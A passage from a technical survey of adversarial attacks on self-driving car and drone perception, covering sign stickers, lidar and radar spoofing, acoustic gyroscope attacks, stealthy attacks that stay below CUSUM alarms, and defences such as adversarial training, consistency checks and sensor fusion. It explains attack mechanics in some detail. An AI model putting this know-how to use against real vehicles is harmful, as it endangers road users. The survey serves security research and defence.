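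The group had full access to both classifiers and cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. With less precise cropping, the black and white stickers produced the chosen speed limit in about 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, and some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases respectively. A car needs a detector, which must find the sign in the whole scene before identifying it. Lu and colleagues found that the altered signs did not fool detectors, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) still judged such signs not dangerous to them. Eykholt and colleagues, however, had already reported that an improved version of their attack fooled a detector called YOLO. None of these experiments involved a production car's complete software.

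An attacker also has to make stickers for each sign separately. *Adversarial camera stickers* instead puts a sticker of carefully chosen dots on the camera lens, which requires access to the camera but affects every object of the targeted kind that the camera sees. In 2017, Brown and colleagues had introduced the adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed picture that an attacker can place almost anywhere in a scene. The patch covers only a small area, but the attacker can change that area as much as they like.

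### Creating points in a laser scan

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. An echo that returns after time *t* comes from an object at distance *c*·*t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so an echo after 100 nanoseconds comes from an object 15 metres away. Each echo becomes a point, and a full scan produces a cloud of points.

To create a false point, an attacker detects the lidar's pulses with a light sensor, waits, and fires a laser of the same wavelength into the receiver. Adding 10 nanoseconds to the delay moves the point 1.5 metres further away. Many lidars fire in a fixed order, so the attacker can time the false echo to match a later pulse instead of the one just detected. The attacker can then choose the point's direction and even place it closer to the car than their own equipment.

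Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that false points alone were not enough to make driving software detect an obstacle. They could reliably place about 60 points in a strip 8 degrees wide. They tried recorded patterns, 100 different angles and 100 random shapes against Apollo, Baidu's driving software, but none produced an obstacle. They then used Apollo's detection model to choose how to rotate, shift and stretch the pattern. With 60 points, this produced a false vehicle close in front of the car in about 75% of 300 recorded scans.

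In Apollo's simulator, the false vehicle made the car plan a stop from 43 km/h within a second. Another false vehicle kept it waiting at a green light. Cao and colleagues had measured indoors what their laser could do and added the false points to recorded data by computer. They had not tried to hit the lidar of a moving car, which they acknowledged would require precise aiming.

### Why sixty points could pass for a car

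A real car a few metres ahead produces around 2,000 points in a scan, so a model that accepts 60 points as a car is missing something. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) investigates what such a model misses.

A real car may return few laser points because another object hides most of it, or because it is far away, where the beams are spread more thinly. Sun and colleagues suspected that models learned to recognise such sparse cars without learning that the sparseness depends on occlusion or distance. To test this, they took recorded scans and moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars, and of 100 cars more than 30 metres away, to a spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor with nothing in between. Three detectors of different designs, Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN, still detected every moved car with almost the same confidence,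 although a solid car in plain view at that distance could not return so few points.

This let an attacker work without any knowledge of the model. Sun and colleagues copied the points of hidden cars or generated similar ones from a computer model of a car, then inserted them into about 15,000 recorded scans. With more than 60 points, the detectors reported a false car in over 80% of scans. For PointPillars and PointRCNN, versions that were better at finding real cars were also easier to fool. As in the earlier study, the group did most of this digitally, with only preliminary tests using a real laser.

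Their first defence, CARLO, checks whether each detected car is consistent with how light travels. A laser beam that passes through a point shows that the space up to there is empty. If much of the space inside the supposed car is empty, or too many beams hit something behind it, CARLO rejects the car. The full check takes about 100 milliseconds per car, which is too slow for driving, so a quicker test handles the clear cases and leaves only the doubtful ones for the full check. This cut the average to 8.5 milliseconds. The average attack success rate, meaning the share of scans in which a false car was accepted, fell to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars that CARLO rejected were false, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away.

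The second defence, SVF, changes the model. It processes the scan from the sensor's viewpoint, where a hidden car appears next to the object hiding it, and gives every point a probability of belonging to a vehicle, which the detector then uses. SVF lowered the attacks' average success rate to 2.3%, but it made the detectors up to 2.8 percentage points less accurate on real cars.

Sun and colleagues also attacked their own defences, assuming an opponent who knew how the defences worked. Against CARLO, the opponent tried to shrink the detected box so that less of it would be empty. Against SVF, the opponent tried to raise the probability given to the false points, but never got it above 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. Both attacks failed, but the opponent could only move and turn the pattern of false points as a whole, and could use at most 200 points. *Navigating Threats*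 (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes later equipment that injects thousands. With that many points, an attacker might create a false car dense enough to pass CARLO's test.

### Removing points

Hiding a real obstacle is usually more dangerous than inventing one. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes how an attacker can hide an obstacle by placing false echoes closer to the sensor than its minimum distance. The sensor then discards genuine points from the obstacle, leaving a gap in the scan where a pedestrian might be.

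Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give each a recognisable "fingerprint". The attacker no longer knows when to fire, so it is harder to make a chosen shape appear in the scan. This does less against an attacker who only wants to destroy the scan. By firing far more rapidly than the lidar, they can overwhelm almost every measurement with false echoes and scatter the points at random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that none of the earlier remedies was sufficient to prevent serious failures such as failing to detect pedestrians. Once the sensor has reduced its measurements to points, the false ones look statistically the same as the real ones. The paper therefore tries to rebuild the scene from the full waveform of light that the receiver recorded.

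An attacker may not need a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports real-world experiments in which ordinary flat mirrors redirected the lidar's beams, adding false objects or hiding real ones. A pulse fingerprint cannot expose this attack because the echoes come from the lidar's own pulses.

The same false points can mislead a car about its position. Many self-driving systems locate themselves by matching a lidar scan to a stored map. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) calculated where along a route this matching was most fragile, then aimed a laser from there at real ground vehicles. All three matching methods they tested produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

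### False radar returns and sound

Most car radars send out a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further. If the frequency rises at rate *S* and the outgoing signal and echo differ in frequency by Δ*f*, a stationary object is at distance *c*·Δ*f*/(2*S*). The radar measures speed from small shifts in the echo between one chirp and the next.

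A spoofer fakes a distance by transmitting an imitation chirp with a slightly different delay, and fakes a speed by adding a gradual shift across chirps. In 15 simulated runs, *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) made a car 60 metres ahead appear to brake hard and reach the victim in about 3.5 seconds. The false distance and speed agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the attack.

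The hard part is copying the chirp. A spoofer must estimate its shape and timing very accurately while correcting for clock errors and both vehicles' movement, as Graff and Humphreys explain in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023). Their tests were simulations. Humphreys had led the satellite spoofing of the drone and the yacht a decade earlier. Many early radar experiments connected attacker and victim by cable, and *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) claims the first demonstration in an unrestricted real-world setting. It also lists countermeasures, including changing the chirp randomly, hopping between frequencies, and varying the radar's transmissions so that it can reject any echo that doesn't match one of them.

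Sound can disturb the gyroscope that helps a drone stay level. A typical gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass on silicon springs. When the drone turns, the mass moves sideways, and the chip converts this movement into a rate of rotation. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, explain that sound near the structure's resonant frequency shakes it strongly, as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. The chip cannot distinguish this shaking from rotation.

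The shaking is far faster than any real turn, but filters don't remove it completely. Because the chip takes readings only at intervals, a vibration of frequency *F* sampled *Fs* times a second appears at |*F* − *k*·*Fs*|, where *k* is the whole number that makes the result smallest. At 1,000 readings a second, a vibration of 20,002 hertz looks like a slow swing of 2 hertz. The flight controller corrects for this imaginary swing and tilts a level drone. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son et al., 2015) reports crashing a small drone with sound. Sound weakens as it spreads, which limits the attack's range, and soundproofing or a better filter before the sampling stage would make the attack harder.

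### Training on attacks

Adversarial training turns the attacker's search into a defence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which Madry and colleagues published in 2017, sets it out as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *J*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

The inner part searches for the most damaging small change to each training image. The outer part adjusts the model to classify the altered image correctly. The program can't find the worst change exactly, so it approximates it with several gradient steps per image before updating the model, which makes training take several times as much computation.

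On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, one such model correctly classified 87% of unaltered images and about 46% under a strong attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. A comparable model with ordinary training correctly classified 95% of unaltered images but almost none under attack. Training for robustness therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and the gain in robustness applied only to the kind and size of change used in training.

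A false lidar echo doesn't fit this formula, because it adds points instead of changing existing ones slightly. Sun and colleagues tried a version anyway, putting two false cars into every training scan. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Both models' accuracy on the hardest real cars, which are largely hidden or cut off, dropped by more than 10%. The models seem to have learned to reject more cars with few lidar points, but not to recognize when a real car should have few.

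### A certificate and its limits

Adversarial training gives no guarantee that a stronger search won't find a mistake. Randomised smoothing does, within a stated distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described it in 2019 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Instead of classifying an image once, the system classifies many copies with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each colour value, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability *pA* and the runner-up *pB*, no change with an L2 size below

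*R* = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time, about 1.28.

If σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a change of size *r* lowers the leading answer's probability to Φ(1.28 − *r*/0.5) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(−1.28 + *r*/0.5). Both reach 0.5 when *r* is about 0.64, so the leading answer stays ahead for any smaller change. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

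A radius of 0.64 is small. With colour values between 0 and 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the radius. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of 0.64 is less than half a step out of 255 per colour value. A sticker, a patch or a slight turn of the sign goes far beyond this. The certificate doesn't cover a spoofed echo, because that isn't a small change to an image. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. In practice the system has to estimate the probabilities, and Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image to do so, far too many for a moving car.

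Some certificates do cover patches. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal's *PatchCleanser* (2021) guaranteed correct answers for 62% of test images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, against a square patch covering 2% of the image, but not against larger patches.

### Defences that only hid the mistakes

Many researchers proposed defences that needed less computation, often reporting high accuracy under attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them, all from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked at least partly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. One way is to round colour values to coarse steps before classification. A tiny change in the image then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's search has no direction to follow. The classifier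 still makes mistakes, though, and an attacker can look for them another way.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced steps such as rounding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. For defences that altered the image at random, they averaged over the random alterations, much as the method used to make the turtle had averaged over viewpoints. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the nine, was about as robust as they had claimed.

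Researchers concluded from this that a defence must be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against that particular defence. This is hard to do well. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although most of the defences' designers had tried to test them adaptively. Designers have little incentive to find an attack that breaks their own defence. This is also a reason for caution about CARLO and SVF, which only their designers tested adaptively in the original study. The same problem later arose with language models.

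Robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, has improved slowly. Going into 2025, the best published results on a standard set of strong attacks were about 75% on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, and 62% on ImageNet, with changes of up to 4. *MeanSparse* (2024) achieved both by adding a filtering step to adversarially trained models. The CIFAR-10 result is well above the 46% of 2017, but the model still misclassifies about one image in four, even though the test has only ten categories and people barely notice the changes.

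No comparable score exists for how well a car withstands stickers, mirrors and false echoes. Of the 115 defence papers in the 2025 review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, 82 concern computer vision in general and only 33 concern autonomous systems. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found too little testing in real-world conditions and too much reliance on short evaluations. Most of the studies attacked one sensor at a time, although most self-driving cars combine several.

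## From 2018: checking sensors against physics and against one another

A false reading from one sensor usually conflicts with other information on board. For example, a sudden jump in the position given by satellite navigation conflicts with the inertial sensors' readings, and a car that appears in a lidar scan should normally appear in the camera image too. From 2018, researchers built detectors for such conflicts in drones and small ground vehicles. Others looked for attacks that cause no conflict, or one too small to raise an alarm.

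### Predicting the next reading

Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds in a physical system, because the system changes according to fixed physical laws. A quadcopter's speed, weight and motor commands largely determine its tilt and position a moment later. A program can therefore predict the next sensor reading and compare it with the real one.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, made the prediction with two equations:

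*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx* + *Du*

Here *x* is the vehicle's current state, *u* the target (such as a commanded tilt), *x*′ the next state and *y* the predicted reading. The group found the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* by running each vehicle through test missions and fitting the numbers to the recordings. Vehicles of one type share the same form of equations, so modelling a new quadcopter only requires fitting new numbers.

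The model is approximate, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. The program adds up the mismatches over a fixed time window, raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold, and otherwise starts again from zero. For the sideways tilt of one quadcopter, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold was 91 degrees of accumulated error. On 11 drones and ground vehicles, the method detected false sensor signals, false motor signals and corrupted control settings, with no false alarms in normal operation. But the group had set each threshold at the largest error in its test missions, and expected unusual manoeuvres and severe disturbances to raise alarms.

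Choi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker does not know at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, its control settings, or the commands it is following. That may be optimistic, because someone who buys the same model of drone can measure its physical properties and control settings, and can guess the commands when the target drone flies in a straight line.

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, changed both the model and the alarm rule. Their model uses the full, non-linear equations of motion. For a quadcopter, one of these is

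vertical acceleration = (*U*/*m*)·cos φ·cos θ − *g*

where *U* is the total thrust, *m* the mass, φ and θ the two tilt angles and *g* gravity. A linear model built around level flight treats both cosines as 1. If the thrust just balances the drone's weight, this puts the predicted acceleration off by 0.15 metres per second squared at a tilt of 10 degrees, and by 2.3 at 40 degrees. A detector with such a model needs a looser threshold to avoid false alarms in sharp turns.

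The new alarm rule is a cumulative sum, known as CUSUM. Let *r*(*k*) be the gap between the predicted and actual reading number *k*, *b* an allowance for ordinary error, and τ the alarm level. The sum *S* starts at zero, and after each reading

*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds τ. With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 2, the sum develops like this:

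| Reading | Every gap 0.9 | Every gap 0.5 | First gap 2.5, then 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.4 (alarm) | 0 | 2.0 |

Gaps of 0.9 each add 0.4 to the sum and raise the alarm at the sixth reading, but gaps held at 0.5 never raise it. The sum does not reset at fixed intervals, so an attacker cannot gain by splitting an attack between two windows.

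In one test, a false satellite position set off the alarm after 0.2 seconds. In another, on a model car that followed a line by camera, a false offset of half a metre set it off after 0.1 seconds. Software inserted the false readings, so the tests don't measure how hard it is to produce such readings with a radio or a laser. Quinonez and colleagues report faster detection and fewer false alarms than with the 2018 method. Wind can still cause a false alarm, because a gust that produces gaps of 0.9 for six readings raises the sum just as an attack would.

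### Staying below the alarm

The most damaging attack that CUSUM misses uses the whole remaining margin at each reading, by introducing a gap of τ + *b* − *S*(*k*). In the example, the first gap is 2.5, which brings the sum to exactly 2, and the attacker can then continue with gaps of 0.5 indefinitely. The attacker must know the detector's predictions and settings to do this. One who knows them only roughly can use smaller gaps and take longer.

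Small gaps between readings and predictions matter because the vehicle uses each accepted reading to update its estimate of its position, and bases its next prediction on that estimate. Suppose a drone receives five satellite positions a second, each half a metre east of the predicted one, and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each. The estimate then drifts east by half a metre a second, or 30 metres in a minute. The autopilot corrects for this imaginary drift by flying west. A drone in open sky might be safe for a minute, but a car drifting at the same rate with half a metre between its wheels and the lane marking would reach the marking in one second.

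Gyroscope errors accumulate similarly, because the vehicle calculates its angle by adding up rates of rotation. Xiao and colleagues note that flight control absorbs most false vibrations above about 5 hertz. A slow, steady error is more dangerous, because a false rotation of half a degree per second adds up to 30 degrees in a minute if no other sensor corrects it.

In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) carried out stealthy attacks on simulated vehicles, a real drone and a real rover, all protected by detectors that used control models. The detectors did not catch the attacks, which could make a vehicle crash or miss its target by a wide margin.

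Quinonez and colleagues argue that no detector of this kind can be perfect, since a drone with an exact model of its own movement would not need sensors. The allowance *b* has to cover the model's ordinary errors, or the sum would climb during normal flight. A better model permits a smaller allowance, which slows the attacker down. Quinonez and colleagues therefore propose judging a detector by how far an attacker can push the vehicle without raising the alarm, which is much more useful than measuring the share of crude attacks detected. They still assume that at least one sensor or motor signal remains genuine and can reveal the false ones, which excludes an attacker who controls every signal.

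### Combining cameras, lidar and radar

A car can compare data from its cameras, lidar and radar to check whether a pedestrian is standing ahead, because it cannot tell this from a model of its own movement. Khan, Islam and Hasan distinguish two main ways of combining the sensors' data.

In early fusion, the software combines raw or lightly processed data before recognising objects. It might project each lidar point onto the camera image, using the known positions of the two sensors, and pass both to a single model. The model can then learn patterns across data from both sensors, but this takes a lot of computation and precise calibration.

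In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches their results. A common test projects the lidar's box around an object onto the camera image. It then divides the area this box shares with the camera's box by the total area the two cover. If this ratio, called intersection over union, is above a threshold, the software treats the two detections as one object.

Late fusion also needs a rule for an object that only one sensor reports. Accepting such reports makes it harder for an attacker to hide a pedestrian but easier to stop the car with a false one. Suppose attacks deceive the lidar in 80% of attempts and the camera in 30%, independently, whether they aim to create a false obstacle or hide a real one. If the software requires both sensors to agree, an attacker who targets both creates a false obstacle in 24% of attempts and hides a real one in 86%. If it accepts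 a report from either sensor, the attacker creates a false obstacle in 86% of attempts and hides a real one in 24%.

Sensor fusion defeats many single-sensor attacks. If an attacker erases an obstacle from the lidar scan, the camera can still detect it. Attackers have responded by breaking the assumption that sensors fail independently or by targeting the sensor with the most influence.

### Attacks designed for fusion

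A car's software usually combines position estimates by giving more weight to the more certain ones. With two estimates, one from satellites and one from matching lidar scans to a map, and uncertainties (standard deviations) σ*G* and σ*L*, the satellite estimate gets the weight

*w* = σ*L*² / (σ*L*² + σ*G*²)

If the lidar estimate is uncertain by 0.1 metres and the satellite estimate by 1 metre, *w* is about 0.01. A false satellite position 10 metres away moves the combined estimate by 0.1 metres. But on a stretch of road with few landmarks, the lidar's uncertainty might rise to 2 metres. *w* is then 0.8, and the same false position moves the estimate by 8 metres. A real system adds inertial readings and may reject sudden jumps, so an attacker has to increase the error gradually.

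Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Drift with Devil* that people generally believed fusion could defeat satellite spoofing in practice, but that nobody had tested this for self-driving cars. They studied a production-grade fusion system and developed an attack called FusionRipper, which waits until the lidar and inertial estimates are both uncertain, then pushes the car's estimated position further and further off. The attacker aims to send the car off the road or onto the wrong side of it. The researchers also found a way to choose the attack's settings in advance, which took half a day at most and gave average success rates above 80% for both aims. The attacker must keep the false signal aligned with the moving car throughout, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the main obstacle.

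A single object can deceive two sensors at once, because its shape affects both the camera image and the lidar echoes. In 2021 Cao and others searched for shapes that would make both detectors miss the object, so that comparing the two sensors wouldn't reveal the error. Khan, Islam and Hasan mention a 2024 attack with objects that also interfered with radar. The attacker needs no laser or precise timing. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that real objects often don't match designs made under ideal conditions closely enough to work reliably.

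The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and others published in 2022, alters only the lidar data. A camera gives an object's direction much more precisely than its distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere within a truncated pyramid, or frustum, that widens away from the camera. The attacker adds false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car, nearer or further away than the car itself. The camera and the lidar then both detect a car in the same direction, but the lidar gives the wrong distance.

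A strict overlap test would limit this attack. A false car of the same size as the real one but at half the distance looks twice as wide and tall, so its box covers four times the area and the overlap ratio can be at most 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the false car could be no nearer than about 28 metres if the real one were 40 metres away. Radar offers another check because it measures distance independently.

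In April 2026 Khan, Islam and Hasan proposed attacking the camera and lidar together by combining an infrared pattern, which the camera would record as a pedestrian, with false lidar points in the same place. The attacker would need a clear line of sight from 10 to 100 metres away, rough knowledge of how the two sensors line up, and timing accurate to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. They tested the attack only digitally, by pasting pictures of pedestrians into recorded street scenes and adding matching clusters of points to the lidar data. In the scene they present, the software detected a false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car with 0.43.

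This is weak evidence against fusion. The software was PointPillars, which Khan, Islam and Hasan call a fusion model when they describe the test but list elsewhere among detectors that use only lidar. If it used only lidar, the pasted picture made no difference. Running the test without the picture would have shown whether it did. The researchers also acknowledge that car cameras filter out most infrared light, so a real attacker would need a far more powerful beam, which might overload the camera instead of producing a convincing image.

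Khan, Islam and Hasan conclude from their review that attackers exploit the redundancy that should keep a car safe, and they object that researchers often recommend sensor fusion without testing it. An extra sensor gives an attacker another input to corrupt, but it makes the car easier to deceive only if that input can override the others, as satellite positions can when the lidar estimate is poor. Otherwise the attacker has to deceive several sensors consistently. Khan, Islam and Hasan attribute the shortage of research on such attacks partly to the cost of equipment and the difficulty of synchronising it. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which fusion made systems more robust against single-sensor attacks, though they found that researchers had tested only four of 59 relevant attacks under fusion. On this evidence, fusion makes most attacks harder, and designers can preserve much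 of that benefit by limiting how far any one sensor can change the result.

Extra sensors of the same kind add much less protection. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that duplicates help against random faults but not against an attacker who has prepared for that type of sensor. Some drones carry inertial units that resonate at different frequencies, so one sound is unlikely to disturb them all. Xiao and colleagues note that electrical interference through a shared cable can still reach every unit, and that adding units means changing both the circuit board and the flight software. They suggest building several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies into one chip.

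### Checking consistency over time and space

Even when an object appears in every sensor's data, a defence can check whether it behaves like a real one. CARLO, the lidar defence described earlier, checks whether laser beams pass through a supposedly solid car. Other checks compare successive scans. If a car is 60 metres ahead in one scan and 50 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, it would have to be approaching at 100 metres per second, which is implausible on any road. A camera check might flag a stop sign that changes into a speed limit sign and back again, or an object that doesn't fit the scene around it.

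These checks rely on attacks being hard to sustain. If a false object appears in 80% of scans, independently each time, the chance that it appears in ten in a row is about 11%. A rule that ignored an object until its tenth consecutive appearance would therefore stop most such attacks. At ten scans a second, it would also delay the response to a real pedestrian by about a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

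Tracking software fills in short gaps because detectors sometimes miss objects even without an attack. This protects against an attacker who can hide a pedestrian only occasionally, but it also helps one whose false car flickers, since the tracker keeps the false car in place between appearances. Jia and others exploited trackers more directly by shifting an object's detected position over a few frames, so that the tracker continued along the wrong path. Most attacks of this kind assume that the car detects objects by camera alone, so their effect on a car that combines sensors is uncertain.

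A check on motion does not catch a false object that moves plausibly. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to create a false car within about 5 metres of a modern lidar, but they describe an easier attack in which the false car appears further away and moves smoothly towards the victim's path. The victim's prediction software then forecasts a collision, and the victim brakes hard although nothing is near it.

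False alarms matter more here than in a drone's motion check, because a child who runs out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly. Software that deleted every suspicious object would sometimes delete a real child from its data. It is safer to keep the object, slow down and wait for more readings, although this lets an attacker slow the car at will. Zhang and colleagues expect consistency checks to work best outdoors, where the surroundings offer many features to compare, though an empty road offers fewer features that could contradict a false reading.

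### Agreement between vehicles

Vehicles can also compare their readings by radio. If a car's satellite position is 40 metres from where its neighbours' sensors place it, at least one of those positions is wrong. A neighbour with a different view may detect a pedestrian whom an attacker has hidden from the first car. Researchers have proposed such checks for satellite positions, camera images and lidar scans.

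Honest vehicles can also disagree, because one car may see a cyclist whom a lorry hides from the rest. Messages also take time to arrive. At 30 metres per second, a position that is 100 milliseconds old is off by 3 metres. The comparison will produce false alarms if it does not correct for this delay, but it will miss small deceptions if it tolerates too much error.

The number of honest vehicles also matters. Suppose five cars each report the position of the same obstacle, and the software takes the middle value. If two cars send false positions, the result still falls within the range of the three honest reports. If three do, whoever controls them can choose the result. A single attacker can do this with one transmitter that poses as three cars, unless every vehicle needs an identity that is hard to forge. Such identities do not stop an attacker who has taken over a real car's software,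 because that car can send correctly signed but false data.

Agreement between vehicles is also weak evidence when all of them are deceived in the same way. An attacker spoofing satellite navigation signals can reach several cars at once, and cars with the same perception software may all misread the same altered sign. Tsai and colleagues add that the method fails completely when no other vehicle is within radio range, so a car cannot depend on it for safety.

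### Continuing after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can do something safer than continue as before. It can, for example, replace the suspect sensor's readings with an estimate from the motion model and the remaining sensors. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, tested software recovery on six vehicle systems, including a real quadcopter and a rover. They report that it prevented crashes under attacks on multiple sensors and during different manoeuvres.

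Such an estimate stays accurate for only a short time. With the inexpensive inertial sensor described earlier, the position is off by 1 metre after about 14 seconds. That is long enough for a car travelling at 108 km/h to brake gently to a halt, which takes 10 seconds. A drone might have time to land, but not to finish a long delivery.

The estimate may also contain false data accepted before the alarm. In the CUSUM example, the vehicle has accepted five false readings by the time the sixth raises the alarm. Recovery software can avoid this by storing past estimates and restarting from one that predates the attack, but it has to judge when the attack began and which sensor is compromised. If it discards a genuine reading and keeps the false one, the vehicle ends up relying on the attacker's data. An attacker who stays below the alarm level never triggers recovery.

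Some attackers may want a car to discard one of its sensors. A burst of laser light that makes the car discard its lidar, for example, could leave it more dependent on satellite positions, which the attacker then falsifies. Designers can reduce this risk by lowering a sensor's weight gradually and having the car slow down as it loses independent sources of information.

Tsai and colleagues apply the same idea to software. Their design switches from a compromised module to a backup when a detector finds abnormal behaviour or an unauthorised change to the program. They tested the detection methods on a small research car by blinding its depth camera and tampering with its perception software. They also recommend using different sensors, algorithms and models, since a backup copy of the same model would make the same mistake.

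## From 2019: tests on commercial vehicles

Researchers usually develop attacks on perception systems using a model they can run and inspect. A car on sale runs software that its maker keeps secret, and that software does much more than recognise objects. In 2019, researchers began testing their attacks on such cars.

### Early tests on driver assistance

Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, reported in 2019 that a few small stickers on the road surface caused a Tesla's software to steer the car into the oncoming lane. In 2020 the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and its cruise control began to accelerate. The same year, Ben Nassi and others projected images onto the road and inserted a stop sign into a billboard video for a fraction of a second. A newer Tesla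 and a camera system from the supplier Mobileye both responded to such images as if they were real.

All of these were driver-assistance systems, which leave a human driver responsible for the car. The tests showed that particular products could be fooled, but not how many others could be. Later studies had the same weakness. Jia and others fooled the sign recognition in one unnamed car model in 2022, and Sato and others did the same with one Tesla model in 2024. Both groups tried each attack on the car only once, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

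### Three attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, to protect the manufacturers, do not reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

They focused on hiding attacks, in which stickers stop a car from detecting a real sign. An attacker who can't inspect the car's model has to design the stickers against a public one and hope they also work on the car. The group picked three attacks that had already transferred from one public model to another: a version of Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign stickers, a 2019 attack by Zhao and others, and the one by Jia and others. For each attack, they designed stickers against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

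Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, including one car that recognised both. Combining these five pairs of car and sign with three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations. The group drove each combination three times at 5 mph across the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed the sign on every run.

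| Attack | Success on other public models, as first published | Combinations in which it worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and others | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and others | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and others | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. For that one function, a car from a leading brand was easier to fool than the public models had been. The other 28 combinations failed on every run, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published results never worked, although it had also fooled a commercial car in its inventors' own test.

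None of the attacks' inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks. The rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better against the models they were designed for, so faulty copies are unlikely to explain the failures. The group also estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the group tested only four models.

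### What a car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

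The design makes sense for drivers, since a stop sign still applies after a lorry has blocked the view of it. Because the car stores a sign after one clear detection, an attack that hides a sign must work during the whole approach, while a false sign has to be detected only once.

Suppose the sign is visible over a distance *d*, the car travels at speed *v*, and it needs a time *t* to memorise what it sees. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*v*·*t*) separate chances to memorise the sign. If *fj* is the share of frames in which the attack works during chance *j*, Wang and colleagues estimate the success of the whole attack as

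hiding a sign: *f*1 · *f*2 · … · *fm*

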